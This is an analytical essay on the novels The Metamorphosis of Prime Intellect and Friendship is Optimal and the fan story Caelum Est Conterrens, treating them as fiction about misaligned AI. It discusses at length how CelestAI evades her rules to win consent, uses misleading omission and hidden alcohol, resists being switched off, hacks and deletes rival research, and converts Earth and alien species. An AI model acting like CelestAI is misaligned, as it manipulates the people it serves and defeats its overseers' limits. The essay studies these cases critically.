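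Much in this chapter supports reading the ending as a liberation. Caroline is overjoyed when she realises where they are. She gives up dying for sport and tells Lawrence that she wants this life to last as long as possible. He reaches a contentment he had never thought possible and falls in love with her. When he dies, she weeps in front of the villagers, who have never seen her cry. Williams supports this reading in his essay on the novel, saying that another day of life becomes worth working for because the two can't be sure of having it.

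But Lawrence breaks down when he thinks of everyone else, and sobs, "I killed them all." If he is right, he and Caroline have wiped out a population larger than that of four hundred worlds, after a short conversation and without asking anyone. Lawrence had even told Caroline that everything would most likely lock up forever. She had argued for going ahead partly to restart the alien worlds, but Williams gives no sign in the last chapter that this happened. Life in the village is also hard. People die in falls, in hunting accidents and in childbirth, and one of Caroline's sons has a painful illness that she can't treat. She knows that some of her descendants will die because they have no bows and must get close to the animals they hunt. She dies still wondering what it would mean if this way of living didn't work either.

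According to a third reading, Lawrence and Caroline never left the simulation. The chief evidence against this is a band of light in the shadow of a leaf. Lawrence recognises it as diffraction, which Prime Intellect normally leaves out, and concludes that this is the real Earth. The two also grow old and die, which nobody did in Cyberspace. But anyone in Cyberspace could have diffraction by asking for it, so the band shows only that this world is more detailed than usual. And a machine that had completely broken down could hardly have grown two new bodies, put the right memories in them and placed each near where its owner had been on the day the machine took over. Prime Intellect also removed the buildings but left a stone fountain standing, which seems more like a deliberate choice than the result of a crash.

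Judging by the last chapter alone, it seems more natural to read the ending as set on the real Earth, because Lawrence knows the simulation better than anyone and the light convinces him. Williams has since leaned towards a simulated Earth. In his essay he imagines an unwritten chapter 9 in which Caroline and Lawrence wake up in Cyberspace. Chapter 8 would then be Prime Intellect's attempt to keep people happy in the long run, after learning that it can't rely entirely on what they think they need. He presents this as one possibility and adds that Caroline would be furious. If it is true, Lawrence may not have killed anybody, but the machine arranged the hardship that made him and Caroline happy, and their deaths were no more permanent than Caroline's earlier ones.

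### Happiness, growth and un-growth

Williams explains the misery in Cyberspace by saying that "fun and happiness are states, but life is a process." In his view, people enjoy even a Rubik's Cube because solving it changes them. As evidence, he describes sitting in casinos with card counters so skilled that they were bored while winning or losing tens of thousands of dollars an hour. They found winning a second million a grind after the adventure of the first.

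Under the heading "Fun Theory", Williams asks whether eternal life will be boring, as Yudkowsky (2002) does in *Singularity Fun Theory*. Williams is unconvinced by the proposal that people will find fulfilment by making themselves more intelligent. He argues that an immortal who keeps growing must eventually run out of room, and so must sometimes "un-grow", which people now do through decay and death. He suggests replacing these with gradual forgetting or a periodic reset, which people would dislike but might have to accept in return for almost endless pleasure.

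How soon a mind runs out of room depends on how fast it grows. In the novel, Prime Intellect works out that the universe can hold about 10⁸¹ bits of data. As an invented example, suppose a mind starts at 10¹⁵ bits and doubles every century. It would fill the universe in about 22,000 years. If it instead grew by 10¹⁵ bits every century, filling the universe would take about 10⁶⁶ centuries. Williams is right that growth can't continue forever in a finite space, but for slow growth the limit is too distant to explain why Caroline is miserable after six hundred years.

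Readers have also attacked his claim that power itself takes away meaning. Gavin, in a 2022 Goodreads review of Williams's novel, complains that it ignores how trillions of people live and describes only the hundred or so "most monstrous and maladapted". The novel shows nobody learning anything with the machine's help, and its scientists run out of questions within a month, though Gavin says mathematicians never would. Matheus, writing on Goodreads in 2019, thinks most people in Cyberspace seem happy and that Caroline destroyed their world out of pride. The text gives him some support, because Lawrence tells Caroline that most people are glad to be rid of pain and death.

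Ahmed, another Goodreads reviewer, agreed in 2016 that people need to work for something, and thought the novel showed well what happens when a machine makes work pointless. That could be true of many people, but the novel can't establish how many. The Death Jockeys are a poor sample of humanity, just as professional gamblers are a poor sample of people with absorbing work. Blackjack, as Williams himself says, is simple enough to master completely, unlike most of what people care about.

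Caroline's own voyage is also evidence against him. For most of a year she works towards a goal with complete concentration in Cyberspace, where she can't permanently die. The work matters to her because Prime Intellect isn't helping and because she wants something at the end of it. If a contract can create those conditions, effort is still possible in a world with Prime Intellect.

Williams's list of what makes his characters angry suggests that their problem is instead having no say over the rules Prime Intellect runs on. Lawrence can't fix the computer, Caroline can't follow the course her life was taking, and Caroline's friend Fred, a murderer, can't kill anybody. Prime Intellect has the unlimited power in this story, and it won't allow any of these things. Most readers will be glad that it stops Fred, but Lawrence and Caroline have a fair complaint even if everyone around them is enjoying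 eternity.

### Publication and readers

Williams had the idea at college in 1982 but didn't know how to end the story, and he later lost the outline. A vivid dream in 1994 led him to write the first chapter. He wrote the others in bursts over about a year, spending perhaps fourteen days actually writing. He says he showed the result to a few friends and made no serious attempt to publish it, but Henrik Ingo wrote in a 2006 book on open source that Williams tried numerous publishers.

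The novel stayed unpublished until readers on Kuro5hin, where Williams was posting articles, encouraged him to put it online for free. Sources disagree on whether this was in 2002 or January 2003. The later date fits better with the Slashdot discussion of February 2003, in which one participant had seen the novel on Kuro5hin "some weeks back". By April 2003 Williams estimated that 5,000 to 10,000 people had read it, and readers had left him $750 in tips. The Lulu paperback followed, which Goodreads dates to 2006.

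Early readers approached it as a book about the Singularity, the point at which machines smarter than humans make the future impossible to predict. The Slashdot reviewer used the term without explaining it, and much of the discussion was about what it meant and whether it was nonsense. In 2004 a reviewer in the magazine *IEEE Security & Privacy* found the book flawed but ranked it among the more important works of fiction on the subject. Hertling recommended it in 2012 to anyone with a deep interest in worlds after the Singularity. Hugo Sereno Ferreira, a Goodreads reviewer, was less impressed in 2014 and contrasted it with Greg Egan's novels, in which immortals do find things to live for.

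Later readers discussed the novel in terms of AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems pursue what people intend. In a 2022 review, Gavin calls it one of the better depictions of a misaligned machine and "a prototype of 'ratfic'", the rationalist fiction associated with LessWrong. He thinks it shows that a machine with 90% of the right goals could still be terrible. By the end of that year, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had included it in the list of recommended books on his website. The internet culture site Know Your Meme records a January 2022 YouTube analysis by Atun-Shei Films in its entry *The Metamorphosis of the Prime Intellect*. Williams said in a 2020 podcast that he had sold an option on the film rights two years earlier.

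Williams has not finished the sequel, *The Transmigration of Prime Intellect*. Everybody wakes up in Cyberspace after chapter 8, although Williams says it won't be quite that simple, and two new characters succeed where Caroline and Lawrence failed. He meant to finish it in 2007, when about a third was written, but he took up experimental building materials. They gave him a purpose, which made it harder to write about people who have none. By January 2017 he said about half was written. He has since published a short sequel called "Upgrade". He wrote on his personal site, localroger, in May 2024 that he still plans to finish the novel but won't force himself if the result wouldn't be worthy of the original.

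## How CelestAI carries out her mandate in Friendship is Optimal

Iceman described *Friendship is Optimal* to LessWrong as a story about "an optimizer", meaning a machine that steers the world towards whatever scores highest under its goal. On 13 November 2012, Iceman submitted the story to FIMFiction's moderators and took down the link to the draft that forum members had been editing. The story went up in parts starting the next day, according to notices on the LessWrong page *Politics Is Upstream of AI*. According to TV Tropes, Iceman also wanted to draw attention to AI research and its safety. In the 2023 blog post *Friendship is Optimal is Science Fiction*, Iceman objects that none of the AI systems people have built look like CelestAI.

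The story begins in mid-2011, in a world where AI research is about thirty years ahead of the real one. The cartoon *My Little Pony: Friendship is Magic* has attracted fans Hasbro never planned for, and the company wants to sell them an online game. Hasbro's executive thinks a game in which players don't spend all their time killing things would be a novelty. Hofvarpnir Studios wins the contract for Equestria Online partly because it is good at procedural generation, in which software creates the game's content as people play. Fans on TV Tropes point out that the studio's name, which belongs to a horse in Norse myth, combines the subjects of its only two games, Equestria Online and the earlier *The Fall of Asgard*.

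### Why Hanna builds CelestAI

Hanna runs the studio and is one of the world's leading experts on AI. For *The Fall of Asgard* she built an AI called Loki, which showed signs of wanting to take over the world, and the studio shut it down. But websites still host copies of her research, and anyone with enough skill can build on it. According to the story's blurb on FIMFiction, an American military contractor is already using it to develop weapons. Hanna fears that somebody will soon build a badly designed machine that destroys humanity, and she wants a safer one to exist first.

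She turns out to be right. A depressed programmer accidentally creates an AI that is about to release an artificial plague, which would fix every human face in something like a smile. CelestAI destroys the AI in time.

*Friendship is Optimal*, a post on the forum of the Eldraeverse, a science fiction setting, describes the humans in the story as absurdly lucky. Under Hanna's machine, most of them survive as recognisable minds and have their values satisfied, which is more than they could expect from the other projects in the story's background.

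Contributors to TV Tropes are harder on Hanna. They say she has tunnel vision, because she is rich enough to build whatever AI she thinks the world needs without tying it to a line of toys. Her hurry explains why she takes a contract that lets her start at once, but not why ponies had to be part of the machine's goal. She could have given it a broader goal and had it run the game as one job among others. The story also hints that she mostly foresees what will happen and accepts it as the best outcome available. If so, she makes a very large decision for everyone else, much as Lawrence does when he leaves the power on in Williams's novel.

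Iceman knew *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*. Hanna dreams that CelestAI discovers a basic law of physics and immediately becomes omnipotent, then scolds herself for magical thinking, since ordinary computer hardware is very unlikely to allow this. CelestAI therefore has to gain power more slowly than Prime Intellect did, starting with a game and a talent for persuasion.

### The goal and its limits

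CelestAI's only goal is to "satisfy human values through friendship and ponies". She repeats the phrase constantly, and when she makes a promise without the last four words, she goes back and adds them.

CelestAI satisfies people's values, which doesn't always mean giving them pleasure. One emigrant, David, has to learn magic from scratch after he becomes a unicorn, almost certainly because he values working things out for himself. CelestAI lets people fight if they want to, because she can't judge anybody's values morally. She even lets a few emigrants die if they ask to and she is convinced that death would satisfy their values. Prime Intellect's First Law rules this out, which Caroline found one of the worst things about her world.

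The words "through friendship and ponies" make the method part of CelestAI's goal. A doctor who cures somebody has probably satisfied that person's values, but CelestAI has no reason to care about the cure unless it involves friendship and ponies. This is why she can't simply improve people's lives in the physical world.

Hanna also writes in limits on how CelestAI may pursue the goal. As TV Tropes contributors describe them, they amount to this:

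- CelestAI may not upload anyone without that person's consent.
- She may alter a person's mind only if the person wants this at a fundamental level and consents aloud or in writing.
- She may not directly coerce anyone into uploading.
- On some occasions she has to tell the truth.

CelestAI has to obey only the exact wording of her limits. A person must say yes to emigrating, but doesn't have to be sober or understand what it involves. Her programmed definition of "coercion" doesn't cover arranging somebody's circumstances until they agree. She rarely lies outright, even when she could, because people might stop trusting her, but she leaves things out and chooses her words carefully. Readers argue about whether consent obtained this way should count.

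The consent rule is also weak because CelestAI needs only one yes and can keep asking. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that she has a 1% chance each month of persuading somebody who has refused so far. She would persuade about 11% of the people she started with after one year, and about 95% after twenty-five years. The people who remained would be the most stubborn, so the chance should fall over time. But CelestAI also learns more about them every month, and their lives outside Equestria get steadily worse, which should raise it.

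These limits protect individuals from having certain things done to them, but they give nobody a veto over the project. The studio could switch off Loki when it became frightening, but CelestAI has a reason to prevent this, because she can't satisfy anyone's values once she is off. The limits also don't restrict what she may do with matter that isn't part of a human, because Hanna didn't think of this.

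CelestAI understands human morality. She claims that her actions aren't unethical by human standards, but she doesn't say whose standards she means.

### Equestria Online

The game runs on the PonyPad, a tablet made for it. A player's pony copies the player's gestures and speech, so the device has to watch and listen constantly. New players start with a pony version of themselves, and some characters warn them not to mention human things to the others.

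CelestAI controls every character that isn't a player, although many players don't realise this at first. Such characters have prewritten lines in most games, but CelestAI's improvise their replies, so a player can talk to them about anything. As Princess Celestia, she also asks players directly what they think of the game.

CelestAI has to know what people's values are before she can satisfy them, and until she uploads people she can only learn about them from the outside. A game is a good way to do this, because players choose their friends, quarrel with strangers and decide what to do with an afternoon. It also serves the rest of her goal, since the players are already making friends with ponies.

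The game awards badges for nearly everything, along with points and a currency called bits. TV Tropes contributors consider these useful only for bragging and for steering players, who like to see a number go up. When David stands up for another pony, his kindness score rises by two, but nobody explains what a unit of kindness represents.

CelestAI builds a "shard" for each person who emigrates, a version of Equestria designed around that person or a small group. Rooms can be larger inside than outside. Ponies are vegetarian, but CelestAI grows plants that taste of meat for those who miss it. She has removed the unpleasant effects of digestion. Pregnancy lasts three months, doesn't hurt and happens only to those who want it. Ponies who "die" feel some pain and then wake up in hospital.

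She also makes most of the other ponies. David's shard has about twenty mares for every stallion, and the shard of Hanna's colleague Lars has nearly a hundred. She designs these ponies to satisfy the values of the human at the centre of the shard, and they are happy with their lives. Iceman has said that CelestAI values them as much as humans. This means she doesn't treat them as props, but also that minds she designed for other people's benefit could easily outnumber the people she was supposed to serve.

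A shared world would probably satisfy most people less well, because a neighbour who suits one person may annoy another. CelestAI avoids this conflict by giving people separate worlds and inventing neighbours to suit them. Her goal includes friendship, but it doesn't require the friends to be people who existed before.

### From the game to emigration

CelestAI invents a way to upload human minds. The process destroys the human body and makes the move to Equestria permanent. Uploading serves her goal better than the game does because she knows an uploaded mind completely and can protect it from disease and accidents. It also lets her turn humans into ponies.

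CelestAI needs money and permission to offer emigration, so she negotiates a deal with Hasbro. Lars has a low opinion of the deal but goes along with it because the studio will make a fortune and he can take credit for the idea. Equestria Experience centres then open to the public, where visitors can try Equestria temporarily or emigrate.

Many of the first emigrants have terminal illnesses. This probably makes uploading much more acceptable, because opponents have to tell dying people to refuse the only treatment left. CelestAI's mandate also gives her a reason to upload these patients, since the dead have no values she can satisfy. Another early emigrant, Rachel, runs away from an abusive mother to a centre and becomes a pegasus filly called Almond Tart. Most readers will be relieved for her, but a child fleeing her mother is in a poor position to weigh a permanent decision, and the consent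 rule makes no exception for her.

CelestAI's opponents achieve very little. In Afghanistan, terrorists attempt suicide bombings at the centres. At another centre, a furious restaurant owner smashes a statue of the pony Pinkie Pie with a frying pan, then threatens Lars with the pan.

Meanwhile, CelestAI deals with the danger Hanna was worried about. She breaks into every website she can find that holds Hanna's research and deletes it. She also persuades as many as possible of the programmers who could build a rival to emigrate. Her goal plainly calls for this, because a hostile AI could kill the people whose values she must satisfy. But those programmers were the people most likely to work out what she was doing and how to stop it, and preventing a rival superintelligence makes humanity much more dependent on her.

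### David becomes Light Sparks

David, the early player whom Iceman follows most closely, is lonely and has no luck with dating. He first enters the game as "Unnamed Unicorn #14", because CelestAI has not yet given him a pony name, and meets Butterscotch, a very shy unicorn whom another pony is harassing. David tells her that she can just block the bully instead of putting up with it or fighting back. She is delighted to have her first friend until she discovers that he has only a placeholder name.

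David and Butterscotch begin a romance while he is still human. At this stage CelestAI runs Butterscotch, who isn't yet a separate person. CelestAI probably also arranged the scene in which David got to be kind and brave, which would mean that he passed a test designed to suit him.

When CelestAI wants him to emigrate, she uses what she knows about his loneliness. She tells him that most of the attractive women at college chase a minority of "alpha bad boys", and that people have lied to him all his life about girls wanting somebody nice. Iceman never shows whether this is true, but a miserable young man might accept it without much evidence, and it persuades him.

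He becomes Light Sparks. CelestAI makes Butterscotch a real mind by giving her a neural network of her own. She keeps most of Butterscotch's history but rewrites parts of it, including the constant bullying. Light Sparks and Butterscotch are nervous when they meet properly. They go home and end up cuddling, and the game awards him an achievement for it.

Light Sparks studies magic. The solution to one of his puzzles includes the Konami Code, a sequence of button presses that unlocked extras in old video games, which is the kind of joke he would enjoy finding. Later he compares the bits he has received for an epiphany with the bits for a very good round of sex, and privately wonders whether the epiphany will really make him four times as happy. CelestAI could know the answer because she understands his mind completely, but he has only the number she gives him.

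David has gained somebody who loves him, absorbing work and a life that needn't end, but he has lost his human body and most of the world he shared with other people. His friend James has also emigrated and runs a coffee shop under the name Dark Roast, but the shop connects to David's shard only some of the time. Uploading has also altered David's mind, because it enables emigrants to move like ponies, understand ponies' social gestures and find ponies attractive. He seems entirely content, and it is hard to say that he would have been better off alone, but CelestAI chose what to tell him about women and benefited from his believing it.

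### Lars becomes Hoppy Times

Lars is a much harder case for CelestAI. He cares about money and status, and he thinks ponies are for girls. He becomes rich from the game and from emigration, but his money buys less and less as the people who used to supply things leave for Equestria. He complains that he never gets to enjoy the money.

CelestAI then makes him come to a centre to talk to her. She calls him Hoppy Times, the pony name she picked for him, and he gets so angry that smoke literally comes out of his ears. He argues that engineering events until somebody gives in is coercion. She replies that it isn't coercion by the definition in her program, which is true but doesn't answer his objection. He gets drunk on one virtual beer, and Iceman suggests that she has put a large amount of real alcohol into his bloodstream. He then agrees to emigrate.

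Most legal systems would not recognise that agreement. CelestAI needs only the right words, though, and Lars has said them.

His first month as a pony is miserable. At the end of it he learns that CelestAI could have changed him at the start so that he enjoyed being a pony, but that he would have refused if she had offered. He asks why she didn't arrange for him to decide he wanted the change. She stares at him, and he realises that this is what she has done.

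The second limit ought to have protected Lars, because CelestAI may not alter a mind unless its owner really wants her to. He didn't want it on the first day, so she said nothing, let him be unhappy in a body he had never wanted, and waited until he asked. A month of unhappiness counts against her goal, but very little compared with the endless satisfaction that follows. The rule requires Lars to want the change when she makes it, but doesn't cover how he came to want it.

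After the change, Hoppy Times spends most of his time drinking and having sex, and enjoys both. He has lost his fortune, which was becoming worthless anyway, and his dislike of being a pony. His case is hard to judge by asking him, because the change removed his objection. Before the change, he was miserable for a month, and CelestAI didn't tell him that she could end his misery whenever he asked.

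He was hardly innocent himself. He had sold emigration to other people for the money, while thinking it was a bad deal.

### Hanna becomes Princess Luna

Hanna loved My Little Pony as a child. When she emigrates, CelestAI makes her an alicorn, a pony with both wings and a horn, rather than an ordinary pony like most people. She takes the form of Princess Luna, Celestia's sister in the cartoon. Iceman strongly implies that Hanna and CelestAI sleep together. The relationship is strange, since Hanna also made CelestAI and is in a sense her mother.

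Hanna is later surprised to discover how many other emigrants CelestAI has slept with because they wanted it, then reflects that she is in no position to judge. The moment is funny, but it also shows that Hanna, who made CelestAI, now receives the same service as the customers. CelestAI has told others that she befriends people for a purpose and that this doesn't make the friendship any less real. Hanna knows better than anybody how literally to take this, because she wrote the purpose.

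Hanna most wanted CelestAI to prevent the danger that frightened her, a hostile AI killing everyone, and that has not happened. She also gains a companion who understands her completely. In return, she has given up her independence from CelestAI. She must raise any remaining objection from inside a world that CelestAI computes, with a mind that CelestAI understands. If she foresaw most of the outcome, this may trouble her less than it would someone else.

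It is unclear whether Hanna ever learns how far CelestAI goes outside Equestria. TV Tropes considers it likely that nobody inside Equestria will ever realise what is happening outside or be able to stop it. CelestAI has no reason to tell Hanna unless knowing would satisfy Hanna's values.

### The emptying of the Earth

Each person who emigrates makes the Earth a worse place to stay, so the next departure is a little easier to justify. The people who do essential but tedious jobs have the most to gain by leaving, and everybody else depends on them. Fans on TV Tropes consider the position of those who refuse to leave, and have to watch civilisation slowly collapse around them, one of the most frightening things in the story.

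CelestAI doesn't need to threaten these people. A man whose town no longer has a doctor or a power supply has good reason to emigrate, and he has it because she persuaded the doctor and the engineers to go. Hanna's rule protects his right to refuse, but not the conditions he would need to live with that choice. Nobody says that the first families to leave a declining town have coerced the last, but those families didn't plan the decline. CelestAI can predict its effect on each person who remains, and she wants them all to come.

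Within a few decades she has persuaded nearly everyone to move to Equestria. She fails to persuade the last man on Earth, who dies without agreeing, so the consent rule binds her even when nobody is left to enforce it. His refusal is a small loss to her because every other surviving human is already in Equestria.

Shortly afterwards she begins converting the planet into computronium, matter arranged to do as much computing as possible, which kills every remaining animal and plant. Many of the emigrants must have cared about forests, whales or their own dogs. If satisfying those values required the real animals to survive, destroying them would count as a serious loss, but CelestAI seems to regard satisfaction as something she can measure in a person's mind, and she can satisfy a whale lover with simulated whales in Equestria.

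### Other galaxies and the six-limbed aliens

CelestAI has more than enough resources to run Equestria adequately. She keeps expanding because her goal sets no limit on how much she should satisfy people's values. With more computers, she can simulate more life for each emigrant and keep it going for longer. By the end, she runs all the shards many times faster than real time, and some emigrants have asked for greater intelligence or better memories. Very few get bored, partly because she can remove boredom from anybody who wants her to.

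CelestAI converts the Milky Way, sends copies of herself to other galaxies and intends eventually to use all the matter in the universe. Her probes can't travel faster than light, so this takes a very long time, and Equestria goes on growing for hundreds of millions of years. As an invented example, a probe moving at a tenth of the speed of light would need about 25 million years to reach Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, roughly 2.5 million light years away.

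CelestAI finds planets with intelligent inhabitants and has to determine whether each species is human. She uses the definition Hanna gave her, which seems to depend on whether an organism's brain is structured like a human brain. If it isn't, she treats the inhabitants as raw material and kills them without asking, as she killed the animals on Earth, because the consent rule applies only to humans.

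In a distant galaxy, CelestAI discovers a six-limbed species. She observes that most people wouldn't consider these creatures human. But they meet the definition of human, so their values count, and she starts trying to persuade them to upload.

Hanna could not easily have written a narrower definition, although this one looks careless. If she had defined humans by their DNA or their bodies, every emigrant would have stopped being human on arrival in Equestria, and CelestAI would have had no further reason to look after them. A definition that covers people who exist only as software has to describe minds in some way, so it will also cover any alien whose mind has a similar structure.

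Hanna could have written a broader definition that included every creature that can suffer or make plans, and CelestAI would then have had to spare far more of the universe. But she was designing a machine for a toy company's customers, all of whom were plainly human, and she was worried about protecting humanity from other people's AIs. Similarity is also a matter of degree, so CelestAI's program must contain a cut-off. Two species could be equally intelligent and equally fond of their children, but if one had brains slightly more like ours and only that one met the cut-off, CelestAI would offer it immortality and turn the other into hardware to run it on.

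CelestAI keeps nothing of the species that fail her test, and the emigrants whose values she satisfies have no say in this. Prime Intellect, by contrast, kept its aliens in storage, so Caroline could hope to have them restarted.

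## Endless life as an uploaded pony in Caelum Est Conterrens

Iceman gave other writers permission to set stories in the world of *Friendship is Optimal*, and readers call the resulting fan fiction the Optimalverse. *Caelum Est Conterrens*, a novel-length story by the pseudonymous writer Chatoyance, is among the best known. *MLP*, a long essay on the cartoon and its fans, mentions it alongside *Friendship is Optimal*. The heroine, Síofra, is a middle-aged woman who loves Equestria Online. She has to work out what emigrating would mean and whether she can trust CelestAI.

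Chatoyance had already written a lot of pony fiction, most of it set in the world of *The Conversion Bureau*. In that world, Earth is ruined, a magical Equestria appears in the Pacific, and humans can escape by becoming ponies. TV Tropes' *The Chatoverse*, whose contributors are mostly hostile to her, says these stories total more than 800,000 words and complains that the ponies in them are nearly always right. Humans in the stories have no souls, but those who become ponies join the ponies' cycle of reincarnation. CelestAI's Equestria runs on computers, so she can't promise Síofra reincarnation.

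Chatoyance probably began *Caelum Est Conterrens* soon after Iceman's novella came out. One early reader looked forward to reading it over the winter break, and another had been thinking of writing a side story until hers appeared. A reader told her that the last word of the Latin title was in the wrong case, because the verb "to be" takes no object. She asked whether the verb should also move to the end, where Roman authors usually put it. The reader replied that either order was correct, but that one of them kept the allusion to *Friendship is Magic*.

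### Síofra and her PonyPad

Iceman covers human history from the game's launch to the end of the Earth in one short book. Chatoyance goes much more slowly. One reader thought she was filling a gap in the original, which hardly shows how ordinary players become involved enough to consider emigrating.

The first chapter describes Síofra's background at length before she takes her PonyPad home. She is so excited that one reader reported squealing along with her. Chatoyance includes part of an invented user manual. CelestAI then speaks to Síofra and immediately pronounces her name correctly, although many English speakers would get the Irish name wrong.

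In the next part of the story, the narration changes from past to present tense. Síofra's kitchen counters are covered in ramen and she is doing badly at work. One reader complained that the timeline was confusing, because they couldn't tell whether the game had caused this or whether she had lived that way before. CelestAI is offering to rescue Síofra if her life was already empty, but if the game emptied it, the offer is to end a misery that CelestAI helped to cause.

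CelestAI also tells Síofra to go to bed. An ordinary game company would want her to keep playing, but CelestAI eventually needs her to consent to permanent uploading, and she is more likely to consent if she feels looked after. A friend would have sent her to bed too, so Síofra can't learn much about CelestAI's motives from this.

The game has a pause button, which surprised a reader called Genjen, because time goes on for the other players in an online game. Chatoyance explained that it only makes the player's own character untouchable for a while, which is useful for bathroom breaks. Genjen replied that his own PonyPad probably wouldn't have one, since he enjoys the danger of leaving a character unattended. CelestAI would also decide based on what suited his values.

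### How the first readers took it

Many early commenters were delighted. One wrote that the story "satisfies my values through friendship and ponies", and others demanded more chapters. But the same scenes frightened some readers, one of whom called CelestAI "so manipulative".

Two readers, Speven Dillberg and Listic, argued about the moment when CelestAI says Síofra's name. Listic saw nothing creepy in it and suspected that Iceman's novella had left Speven Dillberg nervous. Listic said that games are supposed to address the player, and that a player who wants to be entertained accepts whatever happens. Speven Dillberg admitted to being affected by the novella, but pointed out that existing games only print a name the player has typed, whereas CelestAI pronounces it perfectly and gives no sign of how she knows it. Both describe the scene accurately, but Speven Dillberg seems to have the stronger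 argument, because Listic's willingness to play along is what makes a game a good way for CelestAI to approach people.

They also disagreed about how the story would end. A reader who knew Chatoyance's other work was sure Síofra would be all right, while another took the cover picture to mean that she would regret her decision.

Genjen worried that Chatoyance might change CelestAI's personality to fit the plot, and Iceman answered that this was his main worry too. He conceded that his own novella gave CelestAI much the same voice with everybody, when she ought to speak differently to each person. So a Celestia who didn't sound like his could still be right for Síofra, as long as she followed her programming to its logical conclusion.

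### Whether the pony would be Síofra

Chatoyance asks in her blurb whether Síofra can "even hope to truly understand" what permanent emigration means. CelestAI's rules don't help Síofra understand it, because an exact copy of her would count as human under them whether or not the copy was Síofra.

Síofra cannot find out by asking people who have already emigrated, either. A friend may appear on the PonyPad and say she feels exactly like herself, but a new person with all the friend's memories would say the same and believe it. CelestAI could also produce the whole conversation herself, as she did when Butterscotch, who did not yet have a mind of her own, charmed David. If Síofra emigrated, the resulting pony would be just as confident that it was her, and its confidence would be equally weak evidence.

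Some people hold that a person survives only as long as their body, or at least their brain, does. On this view, each emigrant dies at the centre, and CelestAI has replaced nearly the whole human race with contented ponies who are mistaken about their past. If the scanner left the body unharmed, Síofra would sit up, look at the screen and see a pony who remembers her childhood. She would hardly think she had moved, and if the staff then proposed to kill her, the pony's existence would not console her much. It is hard to see why destroying her body during the scan would give the pony a better claim to be her.

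*Merging with AI would be suicide for the human mind*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes its title from a claim by the philosopher Susan Schneider. One participant, unmoved by the claim, wrote that he doesn't want to die, but that being dead while a superintelligent AI simulates his memories and personality seems to him "the second-best case scenario". He accepts that the simulation might not be him, but would still like to have it.

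The bodily view is harder to defend if the change is slow. Suppose that surgeons replace a thousandth of Síofra's brain each day with electronic parts that do the same job. She goes to work, argues with her friends and notices nothing, and after a thousand days her brain has no living tissue left. If she died, it should have happened on a particular day or gradually over many, but nothing in her behaviour would show when. A defender can reply that gradual replacement preserves a person and sudden replacement doesn't, but that would mean the emigrants die only because CelestAI's method is quick.

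The main alternative is that a person survives through psychological continuity. On this view, Síofra lives on if her memories, character and intentions carry over in the right way, whatever they run on. Hayworth (2010) defends this kind of optimism about uploading in *Killed by bad philosophy*, arguing that preserving a brain and uploading it later is a cure for death. He begins with a patient whose massive aneurysm, deep in the brain, will soon burst, and whose doctor can offer only an untested operation. Accepting the wrong theory of identity could be fatal for such a patient, as it could for the terminally ill people among CelestAI's first emigrants. If Hayworth is right, those who turned her down on philosophical grounds needlessly gave up their chance to survive.

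The Eldraeverse post *Friendship is Optimal* dismisses such worries among Iceman's readers as "wibbling". That is too quick, because a healthy woman of fifty who wrongly refuses to upload can change her mind next year, but if she wrongly accepts, she is dead. Even if she thinks Hayworth is probably right, she has good reason to wait as long as she stays healthy and the power stays on.

Continuity has its own difficulty because software can be copied. The New Atlantis, in an article that goes on to argue that uploading is impossible, describes the hope that people might copy themselves, send the copies off in different directions and merge them again later. Suppose CelestAI runs two ponies from one scan of Síofra, each with all her memories. They can't both be the one woman who lay down in the chair, since they are two ponies who may never meet. Neither has a better claim to be her, so it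 would be arbitrary to say that one is Síofra and the other isn't.

The philosopher Derek Parfit concluded that identity is not what matters. A single pony with Síofra's memories and character would give her most of what she wants from survival. Adding a second takes nothing away from the first, so having two can hardly be as bad as dying, even if neither is strictly her. She therefore has reason to care about the connection between her mind and the later one, which is a matter of degree.

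On Parfit's view, "Will it be me?" may have no useful answer, so Síofra and the other emigrants should ask CelestAI how much of them will carry over. Every emigrant loses a little of themselves at once when they are adjusted to a pony's body. David keeps his love of puzzles and probably has little to complain about. Lars loses a dislike of ponies that was part of his character, so less of him carries over. Parfit's view also makes the decision less frightening, though people who accept it in an argument may still hesitate at the door of the centre.

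### What could go on forever

SF Encyclopedia's *Immortality* observes that writers often treat endless life as a false goal or even a curse. It also points out that endless life is useless without youth, as the myth of Tithonus and Swift's Struldbruggs show. CelestAI's ponies avoid that problem because they don't age. They probably also have backups, which would protect them from fatal accidents. The remaining question is whether their minds can last as long as their bodies.

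Nietzsche's objection to immortality is that it must become repetitious, and the philosopher Bernard Williams's is that it must become boring. *A Séance with an Immortal* (2006), a paper whose narrator claims to be immortal, disputes both. The objections are separate, since someone who has forgotten an experience can enjoy repeating it.

A mind that stays the same size must eventually repeat itself. One with ten bits of memory has 1,024 possible states, so by its 1,025th moment it must have repeated one. Each extra bit doubles the number of states, and a mind as large as a person's would take unimaginably long to run out of new ones. A pony with a fixed memory would start forgetting far sooner, because once her memory is full, she has to lose something old whenever she stores something new.

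Suppose, with invented figures, that Síofra loses half of her remaining human memories every thousand years as a pony. She keeps more than 99.9% of them from one year to the next, so she never feels that she is becoming somebody else. After ten thousand years she has less than a thousandth of them left, and after twenty thousand about a millionth. If survival requires only an unbroken chain of similar minds, she is still alive. On Parfit's view, almost nothing that matters in survival remains, although nobody died and the loss in any single year caused no noticeable harm.

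She could avoid this by letting CelestAI give her more memory. She would still remember her childhood, her job and the ramen, but those memories would make up an ever smaller part of what she knew. If she also became more intelligent, she might regard the woman who bought the PonyPad much as an adult regards her two-year-old self. The novelist Williams thought that an immortal who keeps growing must eventually shrink again, but even before then, growth can change a person as thoroughly as forgetting does.

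Síofra would stay closest to her original self if she stopped changing. With her consent, CelestAI could return her every century to the mind she had on the day she arrived, and she would enjoy her first evening in Equestria again each time. This would preserve her character and human memories, but she would lose everything she had learned and every friend she had made since the last reset. Under a bodily or psychological theory that counts a restored backup as a new person, she would also die every hundred years. CelestAI could instead leave her memories alone and remove only her boredom, as she does for emigrants who ask. Síofra would then remember her earlier picnics and still enjoy the ten-thousandth as much as the first, but she would lose the ability to get bored, which prompts most people to try something else.

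Chatoyance had written about deliberate forgetting before. In *Teacup: Down on the Farm*, according to TV Tropes, the pony Teacup is unhappy about her memories of a hard life on Earth. Others tell her that the memories have value, but she has them erased anyway, and by the end she learns that the advice was right. Unlike Teacup, an emigrant who asked CelestAI to remove her regrets along with her memories would have no way of discovering that she had made a mistake.

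CelestAI has no view of her own about which of these lives is best. She would presumably let a curious pony grow and restore a homesick pony's old self, because that is what each pony values when she asks. But a pony's values change over ten thousand years, and CelestAI arranges what happens to her during that time.

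## People who refuse, help or oppose CelestAI in later Optimalverse stories

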